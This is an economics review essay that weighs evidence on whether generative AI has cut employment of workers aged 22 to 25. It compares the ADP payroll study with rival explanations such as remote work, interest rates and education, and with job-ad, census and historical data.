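ADP handles payroll for companies that employ more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors kept only companies with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a company switching to or from ADP wouldn't look like hiring or layoffs. They counted full-time workers under 70, which gave them 3.5 to 5 million people a month. To look further back, they used a smaller set of companies with records since January 2018.

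Brynjolfsson and his coauthors sorted occupations into five groups using the 2023 AI exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. The least exposed group includes house cleaners, construction laborers and car mechanics, and the most exposed includes accountants, receptionists, customer service representatives and software developers. Each group has a fifth of the occupations, but the most exposed group had 38.3% of the sample's workers in November 2022 and the least exposed had 6.4%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the figures monthly. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors also split workers into age bands and focus on those aged 22 to 25.

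About 30% of the records have no job title. The researchers filled many of these gaps with a title that the same worker had earlier or later. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by 12% with this correction and by 8% without it.

### How the 19% gap arises

Over the same period, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. If both started at 100, they ended at 89 and 110:

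$$\frac{110 - 89}{110} = 0.19$$

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs. Almost half of the 21-point difference comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, and some of that growth may come from people who would otherwise have worked in exposed ones. A 23-year-old who can't find work as a receptionist and becomes a health aide counts as one fewer worker in exposed jobs and one more in less exposed jobs. So the 19% isn't the share of young workers who lost a job to AI, and many of the workers missing from exposed jobs may be working elsewhere.

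The two exposed groups had 57% of this age band's jobs. Their decline took about 6 percentage points off young employment and growth in the other groups added about 4, so the total fell by about 2%. Employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed groups rose by about 10%. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses across the economy.

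The economist Noah Smith responded to the first version in Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again*, objecting that some group of workers always does worse than the rest, and that picking it out afterwards proves little. This objection has become weaker because, by the same measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later, after the researchers had said which group to watch. Chance is now an unlikely explanation, though any lasting cause other than AI could also have widened the gap. Smith also wanted to see other exposure scores. With five alternatives, employment among young workers in the most exposed group fell by 10% to 13%.

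### Fewer hires and automating use

Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided each year's hires and separations by the number of workers a year earlier, and found that both rates had fallen since 2022 in the jobs most exposed to AI and in those least exposed. Among young workers, the separation rate fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, so the employment gap between them must come from hiring. Firms using AI instead of hiring beginners could produce this pattern. A general hiring freeze could too, because workers soon age out of a group that spans only four years, so any hiring slowdown shrinks it quickly.

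The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic's records show, for each occupation, how often people hand a task over to Claude (automating use) and how often they work on it with Claude (complementary use). Brynjolfsson and his coauthors jointly estimated how employment growth varied with each kind of use and with total use. For 22- to 25-year-olds, growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automating use, which is roughly a typical difference between occupations. The difference was 4 points for people aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for people over 40. Complementary use had no clear relation to young employment, but employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew about 2 points faster in occupations with more complementary use. Newer usage records gave similar results.

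There is no obvious reason why a shortage of credit or a shift to remote work would hurt beginners mainly in jobs where people hand tasks over to Claude. But Smith doubted that the labels for Claude's conversations help much in predicting who will lose work. The occupations with the highest share of complementary use include registered nurses and general maintenance workers, who do much of their work with their hands. The labels may therefore partly reflect whether a job is done at a desk, although the results were similar when the researchers left out occupations that hardly use Claude.

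The decline was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most. In those states, employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by about 19%. These states may also have more technology companies and remote jobs, so the comparison adds only a little evidence that AI caused the decline.

### The headline figures of 13%, 16% and 19%

The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* reported a 13% relative decline, and the November version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported 16%. Both figures came from comparing more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, while the 19% is a simple count across all the firms in the sample. The three figures therefore don't form a series, and the widening from 15% to 19% is the better guide to the trend.

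The within-firm results have weakened. Since the first version, the researchers have improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing titles. The original method now gives a decline of about 5% for the most exposed group relative to the least exposed. This is less than half the first estimate and small enough to be chance. The second most exposed group still shows a decline of about 12%. With looser rules about which firms to include, the declines are 7% for the most exposed group and 11% for the second, and neither is likely to be chance.

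Without the within-firm comparison, the most exposed group falls behind the least exposed by 19 percentage points. The two calculations differ in other ways, but much of the gap seems to come from differences between firms. Young people in exposed jobs may have worked for companies that were growing slowly. AI could also have caused that slow growth, if companies that adopted it took customers from others.

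The researchers have also become more cautious. In November 2025 they wrote that worse schooling during the pandemic did not drive their results. In the 2026 version they acknowledge that adjusting for education shrinks the estimate and that some of the divergence predates ChatGPT. They now call their findings "early, descriptive indicators" rather than causal estimates. Their 2026 summary for general readers has a less cautious title, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*.

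### Education as confounder or channel

To test other explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed groups again while holding other features of the occupations fixed. The table shows how many percentage points lower employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was in the most exposed group than in the least exposed group.

| Held fixed | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
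|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| Share of job ads that offer remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 | 17.1 |
| College share, remote-work ads and sensitivity to interest rates | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Education makes by far the biggest difference. It halves the estimate in the first column and leaves an effect in the second that could easily be due to chance.

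Education may be a confounder. The pandemic disrupted schools and colleges, and if recent graduates learned less, employers may have hired fewer of them for all jobs that need a degree. Those jobs also tend to have high AI exposure scores, so the drop in hiring would be wrongly attributed to AI. In that case, 9 points is the better estimate.

The other reading is that AI does best at what colleges teach, such as writing, programming and accounting rules. The share of graduates is then another measure of exposure to AI. Suppose AI is the only cause of the gap, and the exposure score and the college share are equally good but imperfect measures of what AI can do. A regression that includes both will attribute about half of the effect to each, so adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for.

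This could also explain why companies kept hiring older people for exposed jobs, which Smith found odd. The economist Joshua Gans replied that experience complements AI while formal education competes with it. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors used a language model to score ADP's job descriptions for knowledge learned from books and knowledge gained through practice. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in jobs that rely on book knowledge. But this pattern was no longer clear after they adjusted for the share of graduates, so we can't use it to decide between the two explanations.

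Jobs that few graduates do are more informative, because worse college education can't easily explain why companies hired fewer receptionists, for example. In occupations where at most 30% of workers have a degree, employment of young workers still fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, and this difference extended to workers up to age 30. In occupations where at least 70% have a degree, employment of young workers fell overall, and exposure made less difference. These data can't show whether AI caused that overall fall, because none of the least exposed occupations has more than 35% graduates, which leaves no group of graduate jobs with low exposure to AI for comparison.

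### Remote work

Remote work is a strong rival explanation because it changed many of the jobs exposed to AI. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) covers 243 million new hires, mostly from online résumés, and 407 million job ads in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Its rankings of occupations by AI exposure and by how often ads offered remote work had a correlation of 0.77.

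They argue that remote work makes beginners a worse investment, because supervising them takes more effort and they learn more slowly. Suppose a beginner costs a firm $10,000 a year more than they produce during training, and earns it $15,000 a year afterward. If people stay for five years and training takes two, the firm gains $25,000. If training remotely takes three years, the firm gains nothing and would rather hire someone with experience.

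Lambert and Schindler measured how the junior share of new hires changed between 2017–2019 and 2023–2025. When they analyzed AI exposure and remote work separately, one standard deviation more AI exposure was associated with a fall of 1.34 percentage points, and one standard deviation more remote work with a fall of 1.69. When they included both, the effect of remote work was still 1.42 points, but the effect of AI shrank to 0.41 and could be due to chance.

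A standard formula explains the drop. If *b* is the effect of each cause and *r* measures how closely the two scores move together, a study that leaves out remote work will find

$$b_{\text{AI alone}} = b_{\text{AI}} + r \times b_{\text{remote}}$$

With *r* at about 0.65, this gives −0.41 + 0.65 × (−1.42) = −1.33, almost exactly their result for AI alone. By this calculation, more than two-thirds of the apparent effect of AI was due to remote work.

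Lambert and Schindler also looked at which firms had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022. Among firms with similar scores, those with such ads later shifted their hiring about one percentage point further away from beginners. The ads are better evidence than a score, but the study had no equivalent measure of which firms used AI. Earlier research suggests that firms with remote work also adopted generative AI sooner, so AI could account for part of this effect. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labor market, and their results cover only the balance between junior and senior hires up to 2025.

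Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded by adding Lambert and Schindler's own remote-work scores to the ADP data, which reduced their main estimate only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, they got the opposite result. With both measures included, the share of young people among new hires in 2025 was 1.52 points lower than in 2019 for each standard deviation of AI exposure, and 0.59 points higher for each standard deviation of remote work.

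Starting from 2019 makes this result look stronger, because the estimate for AI was already −0.59 in 2018. Measured from 2018, the fall is 0.93 points. Lambert and Schindler define beginners by job title and work history, while the ADP study uses age, so a 35-year-old who retrains as a programmer counts as a beginner only in the first study.

Bank tellers, office clerks and receptionists have high AI exposure but can't easily work from home, so their jobs help a little in separating the effects of AI from those of remote work. Among jobs that people can't do from home, employment of young workers also grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it could still be part of it. Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate by Natalia Emanuel and colleagues that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates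 since 2019.

The two causes may also have worked together. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning), the economist David Deming argues that the pandemic split junior office jobs into separate tasks that machines could read. If a firm put its junior employees' work into written tickets in 2021 and gave those tickets to a chatbot in 2024, neither cause alone would explain the lost jobs.

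### Technology companies and a tax change

Technology companies' cutbacks after heavy hiring during the pandemic don't explain most of the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the 19.3-point estimate fell to 19.0 points when they left out computer occupations and to 16.6 when they left out technology firms.

The same test is evidence against a tax explanation. Until 2022, American companies could deduct all their research spending, including software development, in the year they spent it. Then they had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years, with only a tenth in the first year. A startup that earned $1 million and spent all of it on programmers had a taxable profit of $900,000 and owed $189,000 in federal tax. This gave companies a reason to hire fewer programmers but not fewer receptionists. The gap also kept widening after Congress restored the immediate deduction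 for domestic research in 2025.

Interest rates rose in the same year. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same researchers argue that higher rates are a poor explanation for a decline limited to beginners.

### ADP's customers and the country

The biggest doubt about the 19% is whether it applies outside ADP's records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked it against the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed group in the ADP data, but only 2.2 points less in the survey. The ADP figure is outside the survey's margin of error, which runs from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more, so chance can't explain the difference between the two sources.

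| Sector | Gap in ADP (points) | Gap in survey (points) | Share of young workers, ADP | Share of young workers, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 | 34% | 22% |
| Goods production | −3.7 | +5.7 | 23% | 20% |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 | 18% | 21% |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 | 16% | 24% |
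| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 | 10% | 14% |

Most of the disagreement between ADP and the survey is within sectors, especially education, health and public administration. ADP also has too many young workers in the sector with the largest gap, but this explains little of the disagreement, because weighting ADP's sector gaps by the survey's shares of workers still gives a gap of about 11 points.

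Part of the difference between the ADP and survey results may come from the survey. The Census Bureau changed its population estimates for 2024 and advises against comparing totals across years. Counting respondents without the usual weights raises the survey's gap from 2.2 to 4.7 points. Another part may come from the ADP sample, which leaves out every company founded since 2021. If young people found exposed jobs at new companies instead of older ones, the ADP data would miss those jobs and show only the loss at older companies. The two sources also differ on the least exposed jobs, which grew by 11% to 17% in every sector in the ADP data, while the survey shows almost no growth in those that are full-time.

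Applying the 19% to all young Americans would therefore be wrong. The close match in professional, information and financial services is more reassuring, since these are the industries where language models should matter most. In a Census Bureau working paper, Tucker finds changes in the same direction by age and industry in government payroll data.

### Why pay hardly moved

At every age, inflation-adjusted base pay in the ADP data followed much the same path in jobs more and less exposed to AI. If companies want fewer beginners, beginners' pay should fall too, by the reasoning that Abraham and Kearney applied to the early 2000s. Smith thought the similar pay paths made the AI explanation "a bit fishy".

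The size of the expected pay cut depends on how easily young people can go elsewhere. If η is the percentage by which the supply of workers to an occupation falls when its pay drops by 1%, then roughly

$$\text{fall in pay} = \frac{\text{fall in employment}}{\eta}$$

A 19% fall in employment would come with a 9.5% drop in pay if η is 2, but only a 1.9% drop if η is 10. People in their early twenties have spent little time in any occupation, so η may well be high for them. If so, the effect on pay would be small and hard to detect.

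Pay is also slow to adjust. A company with a standard starting salary may hire three beginners instead of five before it lowers that salary. This is a good explanation for the first year or two, but a weaker one for more than three years of inflation, because a company can cut real pay by leaving the salary unchanged.

Average pay rises when a company hires fewer low-paid beginners, which could hide a pay cut. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who stayed with their employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew somewhat more slowly in jobs more exposed to AI, for older workers as well as young ones. Starting pay for young hires showed no clear relation to exposure. The differences were small in both groups, so the changing mix of workers isn't hiding a large cut in base pay. But base pay leaves out bonuses and company shares, which matter most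 in well-paid exposed jobs.

David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) argue that automation can raise or lower pay, depending on which tasks it takes over. If software takes over the simple parts of a job, the remaining work needs more expertise, fewer people can do it, and their pay rises, but if software takes over the difficult parts, more people can do the job and pay falls. For example, an accounting firm that automates data entry needs fewer but more skilled juniors, while one that automates the judgments can hire less experienced people to check the forms. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors suggest that the two effects may have canceled out so far. That is possible, but the theory can fit rising, falling or flat pay unless researchers first measure which tasks AI has taken over in each occupation.

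Lambert and Schindler found that the gap between senior and junior starting salaries widened in jobs with more remote work, as one would expect if beginners had become less valuable there. The gap tended to narrow in jobs with more AI exposure, which is the opposite of what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners.

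## A hiring slowdown that began before ChatGPT: interest rates and timing

The payroll study measures changes in employment among young workers from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. But employers began to advertise fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI back in spring 2022, just as the Federal Reserve started to raise interest rates. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, so companies put off expanding and hire fewer people. Young workers may therefore have suffered mainly from an ordinary hiring slowdown that was already under way.

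### Job ads and the Federal Reserve

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue for this explanation in *Looking for the Ladder*. Both work on economics at Google, which sells AI and so has an interest in a reassuring answer, but other researchers have since confirmed the main fact they rely on. They used more than 238 million US job ads from Lightcast, which collects them from employers' websites and job boards, and sorted occupations by the same exposure scores as the payroll study. The Federal Reserve first raised interest rates in March 2022. Ads for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April, then fell sharply for the rest of the year.

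They also doubt that AI could have reduced employment so quickly. Almost half of the fall in employment that the payroll study first reported for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Companies couldn't build ChatGPT into their own software until March of that year, and OpenAI released a version with security guarantees for businesses only in August. In a Census Bureau survey at the end of 2023, fewer than 6% of companies with at least 250 employees said they were using AI to produce goods or services. This timing is a strong objection to blaming AI for the losses of 2022 and 2023, but it applies much less to later ones.

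A rise in interest rates affects every employer, so it can explain a gap between occupations only if some are more sensitive to it than others. About 38% of workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these sectors the most sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty, but they didn't measure this sensitivity. Construction also depends heavily on borrowing, yet its exposure scores are mostly low.

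They also cite early 2020, when ads for exposed occupations fell more than others even though generative AI could not have been the reason. But in the payroll data, employment of young workers in exposed occupations rose that year relative to that of young workers in other occupations, so a steep drop in ads doesn't always lead to a steep drop in jobs.

*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, repeats the comparison using Anthropic's score for observed exposure. Ads for more exposed occupations again began to fall behind before ChatGPT, with no clear break after its release, and the gap stabilized after 2023. It concludes that AI may have contributed to the hiring slowdown but isn't the main cause. However, it dates the start of the gap to before 2022, which is a problem for the interest-rate explanation too, because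 rates were still close to zero then.

If AI were doing beginners' work, ads for junior jobs would probably fall more than ads for senior ones. Both of these studies found that the two fell roughly in parallel. However, *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Modestino and Cheng, 2026) found that junior vacancies in software development fell by 14–15% relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release. It found a smaller relative fall in related technical occupations and none in mechanical engineering.

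All three studies use Lightcast's job ads, and their differing results can all be right because an average over many occupations can hide a change in one of them. Modestino and Cheng also found that employers mostly asked for more experience under the same job titles. Lightcast infers seniority partly from the title, so its seniority labels may miss some of this increase.

Job ads also measure hiring imperfectly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Emma Wiles and John Horton suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling. If so, the number of ads could stay steady while hiring falls.

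### How a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group

Iscenko and Curto Millet show that a freeze on all hiring would produce the pattern found in the payroll study, in which employment declined among 22- to 25-year-olds but not among experienced workers. The pattern alone therefore doesn't show that something replaced beginners in particular.

Imagine an occupation with 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65. For one year it hires nobody and lays nobody off. The 100 people who were 25 turn 26, and no new 22-year-olds replace them, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25%, from 400 to 300. The group aged 26 to 30 loses the 100 people who turn 31 but gains the 100 who turn 26, so it stays at 500. Every older group also stays the same size.

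A hiring slowdown explains a gap between younger and older workers. It explains why young workers did worse in exposed occupations than in others only if hiring also slowed more in exposed occupations, as the job ads suggest it did.

The example can also show how such a gap develops. Suppose that the number of 22-year-olds hired each year falls by a fraction *f* and stays at the lower level. After *t* years, the four-year age group has shrunk by

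$$f \times \frac{t}{4} \quad \text{for } t \le 4$$

If *f* is 20%, the loss is 5% after one year, 10% after two and 20% after four. It then stops growing, because employment is down 20% at all four ages. A single lasting drop in hiring therefore produces an employment gap that widens for up to four years. This could explain why the gap in job ads stabilized after 2023 while the gap in employment kept growing.

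A freeze of just one year would instead cut employment in the youngest group by 25% at once. Employment would stay at that lower level while the class that wasn't hired aged from 22 to 25, then recover when that class turned 26.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that a general slowdown could hurt young workers more in exposed jobs, because more of these jobs require a degree, so more people start them at 22 or later. But they found a similar gap between more and less exposed jobs among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where starting ages differ less. They also found no meaningful change in how fast workers aged out of the group or how often they moved between more and less exposed occupations. So aging probably makes the gap larger, but it doesn't explain why hiring fell more in exposed jobs.

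### Unemployment claims and the choice of start date

Unemployment benefit records also show a turning point before ChatGPT. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used monthly claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate unemployment risk for 22 broad occupation groups in each state. This risk is roughly the chance that a worker in the group is claiming benefits in a given month.

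This risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. The difference grew during the pandemic, when many people in exposed jobs could work from home, then shrank sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some later quarters. In the most exposed occupations, the risk began to rise in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's release. The risk had been unusually low in early 2022 and has since been close to its pre-pandemic level, so part of the rise was a return to normal.

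Benefit claims are a poor measure of what the payroll study found, because graduates who never get a first job usually can't claim. Frank and colleagues therefore also studied more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 got a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI than the classes of 2013 to 2020 had at the same point after graduation. This shortfall began before ChatGPT was released. The same classes were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, so their difficulties were not limited to jobs exposed to AI.

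Frank and colleagues then tested whether the change followed interest rates or ChatGPT. In simplified form, their model is

$$\text{gap} = \beta \times \text{interest rate} + \gamma \times \text{after ChatGPT}$$

where the gap compares more and less exposed occupations, and "after ChatGPT" is 0 before the release and 1 afterward. Without the interest rate, the estimated effect of ChatGPT (γ) is large and highly significant. When they include the interest rate, the terms for the period after ChatGPT are no longer significant and explain almost none of the variation.

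An invented example shows why the result changes so much:

| Period | Interest rate | After ChatGPT | Employment in exposed jobs relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Fall 2022 | 3% | 0 | −6 |
| 2024 | 5% | 1 | −10 |

The only solution is β = −2 and γ = 0, so interest rates explain the whole decline. A researcher who leaves them out and compares early 2022 with 2024 would attribute all ten points to ChatGPT.

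Without the middle row, any values of β and γ for which 5β + γ = −10 would fit, including a combination in which rates have no effect. The middle row is evidence about interest rates only if nothing else affected employment in exposed jobs that year. Suppose technology companies ended a hiring boom in the summer of 2022, which permanently lowered employment in those jobs by six points. Then interest rates may have had no effect, and ChatGPT could account for the other four points.

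The actual data are somewhat more informative, because interest rates also rose modestly before the pandemic and fell from September 2024. But rates climbed from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% in mid-2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the middle of that climb, in November 2022. Anyone who compares the years before and after the release is therefore also comparing years of low rates with years of high ones.

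Frank and colleagues don't claim that interest rates were decisive. They also list the end of the technology hiring boom, the change in the tax treatment of research, and remote work, all of which began to affect the same occupations before November 2022. They conclude that the release date of ChatGPT is a poor natural experiment.

AI's effect also may not have started on a particular date. Frank and colleagues note that AI models can handle ever longer tasks. The length of tasks that models complete correctly half the time doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 on, and about every three months since 2024. An effect that grew with these abilities would be small in 2023 and larger in 2025 and 2026. A variable that switches from 0 to 1 in November 2022 is poorly suited to detecting such gradual growth, and these claims data end in October 2025, so they would miss any effect in 2026.

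Employers might also have cut hiring in 2022 because they expected AI to improve, but the evidence for this is weak. In an experiment that Frank and colleagues cite, employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but didn't change their hiring plans.

### The payroll study's reply

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation using estimates by Gregor Zens, Maximilian Böck and Thomas Zörner of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to monetary policy. With this sensitivity held constant, employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI still grew 17.8 percentage points less than in the least exposed, compared with 17.9 points without the adjustment. In the larger sample of firms with records since 2021, the adjustment reduced the gap from 19.3 to 17.4 points.

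The adjustment makes so little difference because, by these estimates, the occupations most exposed to AI are somewhat less sensitive to interest rates than average. Construction jobs, for example, are very sensitive to rates but have low AI exposure. Higher rates should therefore have hurt the less exposed occupations more, which would have narrowed the gap.

Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same research to support the opposite view, because it found that monetary policy particularly affects people whose tasks are easy to automate. But the tasks that earlier machines and software could automate aren't necessarily the ones that language models do well.

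The sensitivity estimates are also a weak test of what happened in 2022. They come from changes in monetary policy before 2020 and mostly reflect effects on goods-producing industries, so they may miss how higher rates affected software companies and banks. They are less detailed than the AI exposure scores and don't distinguish young workers from older ones, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged in their February 2026 note on interest rates. A result that hardly changes after adjusting for these estimates could mean that rates didn't matter or that the estimates measure the wrong kind of sensitivity.

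In the same note, they conceded that factors other than AI probably caused at least part of the decline before 2024. When they compared jobs within the same firm, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. A later start makes AI a more plausible cause, because companies had had more time to adopt it. But the researchers have since improved their data, and the within-firm estimates are now more sensitive to the choice of method, so the 2024 date is uncertain too.

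Their other argument is that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. This is weaker evidence against interest rates as the cause than it seems, since a lasting drop in hiring in the spring of 2022 could keep widening the gap until the spring of 2026. In practice the widening should have ended sooner, because many people start exposed jobs at 23 or 24 or leave them within a few years. If the gap is still growing in 2027, the 2022 hiring slump will no longer be a good explanation, because hiring in those jobs would have to have fallen further behind since then.

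In the payroll data, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose during the pandemic relative to the least exposed, and by mid-2020 it was about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level. By November 2022 it had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level, and it has since fallen about 17 points below that, for a total decline of about 30 points from mid-2020.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat this as evidence that something new was happening, because the end of a pandemic boom should only have returned exposed occupations to their old level. But the relative decline was no faster after ChatGPT than before. Exposed occupations lost the first 13 points in a little under two and a half years and the next 17 in just over three and a half, or about five points a year in both periods.

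How much of the decline a researcher attributes to a new cause therefore depends on what the researcher assumes would otherwise have happened after November 2022. All 17 points need a new explanation if the decline would have stopped at the 2019 level, but none do if it would have continued at the same pace. The first assumption seems more natural for a temporary boom, but remote work and disrupted schooling also began in 2020 and could have prolonged the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention both as plausible contributors alongside AI.

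### Hires in government records

Tucker's Census Bureau study, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), measures hires directly instead of relying on job ads, using government records that link workers to their employers. It focuses on people aged 22 to 24. In the fifth of industry-state combinations most exposed to AI, their employment fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it remained stable in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from an immediate and lasting drop in hires. Tucker found the same association in most sectors, so technology companies alone can't explain it.

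By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but only because employment had shrunk. If a company with 100 young workers hires 50 a year, its hiring rate is 50%. If it later falls to 88 young workers and hires 44, the rate is still 50%, although it hires six fewer people.

Neither explanation easily accounts for the timing. A slowdown in ads that began in the spring should have reduced hiring before November 2022, although many employers recruit graduates months before they start. AI is unlikely to have caused an immediate drop, since few companies were using it. Several large technology companies also announced mass layoffs that November, so ChatGPT's release was not the only change. Tucker found some evidence that trends had shifted around the start of the pandemic. However, new jobs for young workers and hires to replace those who left fell abruptly when ChatGPT was released, compared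 with older workers in the same industries.

Tucker estimated how industries respond to unexpected changes in monetary policy and found that those highly exposed to AI were not especially sensitive. Even so, such changes up to 2023 may explain as much as a quarter of the relative decline in young employment through the second quarter of 2025. If that share applies to the 12% fall, interest rates account for up to three percentage points, leaving at least nine to other causes.

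This is the most useful estimate so far of how much interest rates mattered, but it covers only the unexpected part of monetary policy. After inflation rose sharply in 2022, investors and companies expected many of the rate increases, and the method may not count those, so the full effect of higher rates could be more than a quarter.

### The same comparison in 2001 and 2008

The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes most of young workers' recent difficulties to the business cycle and a meaningful share to growing demand for AI skills, which may raise the requirements for entry-level jobs. This effect differs from displacement because the AI jobs it measures are those where employers want people who can work with AI.

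If downturns always hurt young people most in the kinds of jobs that now have high exposure scores, the recent gap may be nothing new. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked this with the same government records that Tucker used. They sorted industries by AI exposure and compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44:

$$(\text{young, exposed} - \text{young, other}) - (\text{older, exposed} - \text{older, other})$$

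Economists call this a triple difference. The second bracket removes anything that affects both age groups equally in exposed industries. Meng and Chen kept the same industry groups for the earlier episodes, when there were no language models. They used the 21 states with records for all three episodes. The figures are changes in the logarithm of employment, multiplied by 100, which are close to percentage changes.

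| | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Triple difference | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The recent gap of 17.8 points is between those of the two earlier downturns. A gap of this size doesn't distinguish AI from other causes, because it has appeared twice without AI. The match with the payroll study's 17.8 is a coincidence, since the data and the calculation are different.

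The recent gap is still unusual. Meng and Chen calculated the same gap for 30 three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the Great Recession, and nearly all the results were between −8.4 and +8.3. The recent gap is about as large as in a bad recession, although the US economy wasn't in one and employment in other industries was growing. An interest-rate explanation therefore has to account for why one group of young workers did so badly while the economy was still adding jobs.

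In both earlier episodes, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, as expected when a whole industry contracts. This time their employment seems to have grown slightly, though the increase is small enough to be chance. This pattern could arise if employers replaced beginners with AI and kept their experienced staff, or if they stopped hiring and laid off few people. Older workers in exposed industries still did 4.7 points worse than older workers elsewhere, so the weakness isn't entirely confined to the young.

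Both earlier downturns also hit industries with high exposure scores, technology after 2000 and finance in 2008. The recent decline may likewise have more to do with broad sectors than with AI exposure. To test this, Meng and Chen randomly reassigned the exposure labels among industries 999 times. When they shuffled the labels across all industries, a gap as large as the real one almost never appeared. When they shuffled them only within broad sectors, so that a finance industry could trade labels only with other finance industries, a gap that large appeared about 12% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance by the usual standards. The gap could therefore mainly reflect which sectors have many exposed industries, as Iscenko and Curto Millet argue.

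Meng and Chen also built their own measure of interest-rate sensitivity, and the gap remained when they left out the most sensitive industries. But those industries had not clearly lost more jobs than others after rates rose in 2022, so the measure didn't work well for that period. They conclude that they can't rule out interest rates as a cause. Two research teams have now adjusted for interest-rate sensitivity, and both had to use pre-pandemic measures that may not fit what happened in 2022.

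The gap was also larger at the end of the period. In a version of the comparison that covers more states, it averaged 7.6 points from early 2023 to mid-2025 and 15.6 points in the second half of 2025. The monthly household survey shows almost no gap until June 2025, then a gap of 12.7 points over the following 15 months. That later gap shrinks to 2 points, which could be due to chance, when each combination of occupation, state and month is given equal weight. A late increase fits improving AI better than a rise in interest rates that ended in 2023, but a long hiring slowdown can also have delayed effects. Industry-level records can't separate these explanations because they don't show whether the companies that hired fewer beginners were the ones using AI.

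## Comparing workplaces that use AI with those that do not

In an exposure comparison between bookkeepers and carpenters, anything that hurts bookkeepers in general can look like an effect of AI. An adoption comparison reduces this problem by comparing bookkeepers at firms that use AI with bookkeepers at firms that don't. Higher interest rates or a weak class of graduates affect both groups, so much of their effect cancels out.

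Suppose employment of bookkeepers at a firm changes by *o* + *s* + *a*, where *o* is a shock to the whole occupation, *s* is a shock to that kind of firm, and *a* is the effect of AI. With *A* for adopters and *N* for non-adopters, subtraction gives

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_A - a_N) + (s_A - s_N)$$

The occupational shock *o* cancels out. But the result is the effect of AI on adopters only if the two kinds of firm would have developed alike without AI, AI has no effect on non-adopters, and the researcher knows which firms have adopted it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call such comparisons promising but point to a 2026 paper by Chandar and Klein Teeselink that describes four weaknesses: firms choose whether to adopt AI, adoption is hard to measure, firms may act in anticipation of AI, and one firm's adoption affects others.

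### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

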